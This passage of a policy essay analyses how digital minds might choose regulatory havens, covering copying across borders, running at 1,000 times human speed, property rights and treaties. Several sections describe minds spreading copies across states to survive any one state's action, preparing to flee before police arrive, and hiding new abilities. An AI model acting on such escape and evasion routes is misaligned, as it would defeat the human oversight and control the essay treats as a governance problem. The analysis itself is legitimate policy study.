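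A mind might also own the machines it ran on, directly or through something like the automated company in Argentina's bill. It would then not need to rent them, but it would be less mobile. It could copy itself abroad in minutes, but its chips would stay behind under the host state's control, and it would probably have to rent machines in the new country. Its ownership would also depend on the host state's willingness to enforce it.

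### Moving by copying

A digital mind could run in several states at once because it moves by copying, whereas a ship may fly only one flag at a time and a company is normally incorporated in one state.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a copy of a person is the same person. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list tentative claims that they do not yet fully endorse. One is that "teleportation" from one computer to another can satisfy a mind's interest in its own survival, and need not be wrong if the mind consents. Someone who disagreed would say that the move kills one mind and creates a replica elsewhere. Minds that accepted the claim would find it easy to emigrate, while those that rejected it might put up with almost any law at home rather than move. Their makers could therefore affect how mobile they were by training them to hold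 one view or the other.

A mind that copied itself abroad would also have to decide whether to keep the original. If the original kept running, the home state would still have power over it. If the mind deleted the original, its old host might still have a backup. Both copies could claim the same bank account, and both might owe the same debts. States would need rules for this, and one state's rules would not bind another.

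LoPucki noticed an advantage of copies when he wrote about companies run by software. In a passage that *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes, he imagines copies in three jurisdictions. A court order against one would not affect the others, and a new company could take as little as an hour and $70 to form. For a company this is nearly pure gain, because its owner does not care which copy survives. A mind that cared about its own treatment would gain less. Suppose that it runs in four states, and that each host has a 5% chance each year of destroying the copy it holds. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all four in one year is

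0.05⁴ ≈ 6 in a million.

Now suppose that each host instead has a 5% chance of stealing its copy and putting it to work. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%,

compared with 5% for a mind that stayed in one place. Spreading out protects a mind against destruction but exposes it more to theft and abuse.

Bostrom and Shulman expect that copying digital minds could produce organisations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. If the members ran in many countries, the organisation could survive the actions of any single state. Threats of punishment would have little effect on the members, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or the people who created it.

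### A thousand times faster

Bostrom and Shulman also hold that the time a mind experiences is proportional to its computing speed. The economist Robin Hanson has written a book about a future economy of emulated human brains, which he calls "ems". He expects them to typically run at 1,000 times human speed, according to MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016). The table applies that figure to some of the delays in earlier cases.

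| Event | Clock time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A message from London to New York and back | 0.07 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Copying a one-terabyte mind abroad | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| Overnight closure of an office | 8 hours | 11 months |
| Passing a law | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| The wait from Liberia's first ship to the Paris agreement | 33 years | 33,000 years |

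A firm will usually wait two years for a slow regulator if it believes the promised date. A digital mind that ran fast enough to experience those two years as 2,000 would have far more reason to leave if no law protected it in the meantime. It could instead ask its host to pause it, or run it slowly, until the law passed. That would make the wait feel short, but the mind could not object to anything while paused, so it would have to trust the host completely.

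Speed would also give a mind more time to react. If police needed an hour to reach a data centre, a mind inside it would have six weeks of its own time to prepare. Thinking faster would not speed up the copying, though, so with ten minutes' notice the mind could think for a week about where to go and still not finish sending the file.

A fast mind also needs more hardware, because running 1,000 times faster takes about 1,000 times as much computing per hour. The fastest minds, which have the most reason to be impatient, would therefore depend most on large data centres, and few countries have those. A mind willing to run at human speed could choose among many more countries.

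### What a haven would have to sell

A shipowner chooses a flag mainly for cheaper crews and lower taxes. A digital mind would probably care more about safety, because whoever runs its computer can pause, alter or copy it, or read its thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman warn that this could happen unseen inside a machine, and that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. A haven for minds would have to promise credibly that neither it nor its data centres would do these things. HavenCo could not rely on such a promise even for its servers, because the family that took them over also controlled the only courts.

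To explain why some promises are more believable than others, Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. If one attacks while the other holds back, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if both hold back, each gets 3,000. Each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack. A legal promise not to delete or mistreat AIs does little to help, because humans give something up every day they keep it, and the AIs will expect humans to break it when they would gain by doing so.

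Trade changes the calculation because both sides gain from it. In the model, each player gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Their argument requires only that AIs respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

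Their paper is about preventing war between humans and AIs, but the reasoning also applies to a government deciding whether to rob its guests. It has a gap there. The model treats distant income as worth as much as income today. Suppose that a haven values each exchange slightly less than the one before it, by a fraction d. All its future exchanges are then worth 3 ÷ d together, and keeping its word pays only if

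3 ÷ d > 5,000,

which means that d has to be below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but above this threshold no number is enough. A government close to bankruptcy or a coup may well discount the future by more than 20% a year. A rich host with a large volume of trade would pass the test easily, so minds would have good reason to avoid small, desperate havens even if these offered the best terms.

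Host states would be more tempted to exploit digital minds if they could copy them. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies cannot vote, yet governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because the companies' business is worth more. Much of that restraint comes from the companies' ability to take their staff and knowledge elsewhere. A digital mind could not be sure that leaving would deprive the host of anything, since the host might keep a copy and put it to work. The host would then lose little, and minds might need political voice to protect themselves. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights.

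Technology could make a host state's promise easier to check. Some AI chips, including the H100, can already encrypt data while they process it, so that the data centre's operator cannot read it, though the operator could still cut the power. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using digital minds as inspectors. An inspector would search a private computer, report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memory of everything else. Anyone could study its code beforehand. But the host state would have to admit the inspector, and a state that meant to cheat might refuse or try to tamper with it.

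### Hanson's cities

Hanson's work on emulated brains suggests that a mind living in a remote haven would be at a large economic disadvantage. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he cites research on today's cities showing that doubling a city's population tends to raise output per person by about 10%, but also raises traffic congestion costs by 34%, which limits how large cities can grow. Emulated workers could meet over communication lines without travelling, so congestion would limit their cities much less. He concludes that most of them might live in a handful of huge, dense cities, or even just one, and that only a few large nations would then matter.

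Signal delay would have a similar effect. Two minds running at 1,000 times human speed on opposite sides of the Atlantic would wait more than a minute for each reply. In his blog post *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson imagines residents bidding for locations by specifying, among other things, their communication distance from particular neighbours, their power and cooling, and the delay and expense of moving hardware in and out.

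Suppose that a haven has a thousandth of the main city's population, which puts it about ten doublings behind. If the 10% gain held at every doubling, each resident of the city would produce

1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times

as much as a resident of the haven. A mind that moved there would lose about 60% of its output, more than almost any tax would take. Liberia had no such handicap, because a ship can earn the same freight under any flag. So if Hanson is right, a small state could not easily undercut a large one for minds that work with other minds. It might still attract those that work alone, or those in serious danger at home.

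Hanson's scenario rests on bold assumptions. He thinks such an economy might double every month or faster, which would make it 17 million times larger over a two-year legislative process, so a state that wanted to host it would have to prepare its laws beforehand. He also told MIT IDE that the era might last only a year or two. He advised people to be ready to create enough "regulatory flexibility" to allow rapid development nearby, and to consider teaching their children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation. In giving this advice, he assumes that places will compete to host it.

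### How competition could raise protection

The case for a race to the top is strongest for a mind that chooses its own host. Such a mind would itself suffer under a bad law, like a family choosing a town in Tiebout's model. To attract it, states would have to offer stable taxes, courts that enforce its contracts, and strict limits on what a host may read or copy. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about traders in general, who do better in a jurisdiction that enforces contracts vigorously than in one where people can easily break them.

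They also give an example of a state that drove mobile clients away. The Portuguese Inquisition took all the assets of its victims, many of whom were wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, and used the money to find more victims. Lenders could not recover loans from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants. Many of the persecuted merchants moved to Amsterdam, which tolerated them and gained their trade.

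Unlike those merchants, most digital minds might not have money. Hanson expects easy copying to push the wages of ems (brain emulations) down until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Bostrom and Shulman worry that if employers wanted compliant workers, an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, even though each copy had consented. Minds that could only just pay for their computing would have to choose the cheapest host, whatever its laws. The profits would go to whoever owned the chips, and states would have more reason to please those owners than to please the minds.

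Limits on copying would keep wages up, but states that depended on rent from data centres would gain from allowing more copies. A generous state would also need limits. If a mind and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, they would outnumber a million citizens in 20 days, provided that they could get the hardware. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a state could not keep one vote per person, or a universal safety net, without regulating copying. A state might therefore offer either generous rights to a limited number of minds or very basic rights to any that could pay.

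Rights that benefit digital minds may be bad for everyone else. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should not have rights to reproduce without oversight, to comprehensive privacy or to improve themselves. AIs that used those rights could quickly outnumber humans or hide new abilities, which would give humans more reason to attack first. A haven could offer those same rights, and its neighbours would see a race to the bottom even though its residents would see their treatment improving.

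### How competition could lower protection

When a firm owns a digital mind, the firm is the state's client and the mind cannot leave. The mind is in a worse position than an abandoned seafarer, who can at least contact a union. The host government would have little reason to count the harm to minds that could not vote or complain, so it would seem to lose almost nothing by loosening its rules. Even a state that cared about digital minds might relax its law, reasoning that the owners would otherwise move them somewhere worse.

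Bostrom and Shulman fear an outcome like factory farming. Customers might not prevent it, since Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that many consumers will pay only a little to reduce animal suffering. Customers also might not notice the mistreatment, because a legal memo or a piece of software looks the same however its author was treated.

An importing state could ban products made by mistreated digital minds, and trade law leaves some room for this. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the European Union could restrict seal products on moral grounds because of how hunters killed the animals, though it objected to the way the exceptions worked. A ban on AI services would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can recognise a sealskin but would need inspectors inside foreign data centres to learn how a mind had been treated. A practical rule might work like port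 state control and admit AI services only from data centres that had passed an inspection.

Other harms could cross borders directly. Some owners would want a place to run minds that their home state considered dangerous, and a criminal or badly designed mind could attack computers anywhere. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern whatever happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. No state can do that alone, because it cannot search computers in another state without that state's consent. Doing so would take either a worldwide agreement or a way to keep the hardware from states that refuse to join one.

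As with ship registers, a haven's behaviour would depend partly on which clients it wanted to keep. A country with large data centres, foreign investors and many exports would have a lot to lose from sheltering abusive owners or dangerous minds. A poor country with a few hundred smuggled chips would risk much less, and the hosting fees might matter a great deal to its government.

### Few chips and distant customers

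Competition of either sort may never get far, because few states could take part. Most AI computing is in the United States, and American export rules apply to many of the chips elsewhere. Washington could refuse chips to any country that gave digital minds property rights or let owners abuse them. But the trillion-weight model in the earlier example fits on two servers. If a mind were no larger, a government that wanted to shelter a few would need very little hardware. The rules would have much more effect on havens that hoped to make money from thousands of fast minds.

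The location of customers also limits what a digital mind could gain by moving. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California applies its AI laws based on where the user is, regardless of where the company is registered. One of these laws covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. A mind in a haven that wanted Californian customers would have to comply, just as a foreign developer does now. The EU AI Act has a similar reach because it covers AI output used in the Union, though *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a possible way around this rule. If a person abroad consulted an AI system but made the final decision, it would be debatable whether the system had produced the output used in Europe.

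These laws protect users, not the minds that serve them, so an owner could mistreat a mind abroad and still comply. They would also be less effective in an economy like Hanson's, where emulations do nearly all the work and trade mostly with one another. A haven whose residents were each other's customers could ignore the threat of exclusion, as the tankers of the shadow fleet largely do.

### How many holdouts a treaty could bear

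States could agree on common rules. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which sets out the A-corp proposal, accepts that registering AI agents will eventually require international coordination, because agents operate globally. But governments took decades to organise port inspections and the minimum tax, and Hanson's era might be over in two years, so governments would have to agree before anyone knew whether digital minds were possible.

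Bostrom and Shulman think AI could help enforce a treaty. Two governments that distrusted each other could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI committed to carrying out the agreement, and each could check its design. The plan fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. They suggest having the less skilled side design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, which works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough one. They are less sure that AI would help governments reach an agreement.

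The number of states that could safely stay outside a treaty depends on which ones they were and what the treaty was for. Suppose that its purpose is to protect minds from their owners. If the United States, China and Taiwan joined and every other country refused, the holdouts would have at most 18 of every 100 units of today's AI computing. If the members also stopped selling them chips while world capacity grew to 330 units, as it would in a year at the recent rate, the holdouts' share would fall to

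18 ÷ 330 = 5.5%.

Some smuggling would raise that figure, but most minds would still run under the treaty. If every country except the United States joined, 72% of the computing would be outside it. A treaty of this kind could work even if more than a hundred small countries stayed out, but not if the United States did.

A treaty meant to contain dangerous minds could tolerate far fewer holdouts. One copy in one willing state might do serious damage abroad, and it could send out further copies. Export controls would not reliably keep two servers out of a country that wanted them. The treaty's members would have to defend their own networks and cut off the holdout's payments and connections. They would have to do this within hours, against a mind that could do six weeks of thinking in each hour.

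A third kind of treaty might bind its members to deny digital minds any rights. If some of those minds could suffer, states outside the treaty would be their only refuge, and the worst result would be for every state to join. Governments therefore have reason to be careful about what they agree to while they cannot tell which systems, if any, have minds. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, and they note that copies of a treaty bot could enforce a bad agreement as faithfully as a good one.
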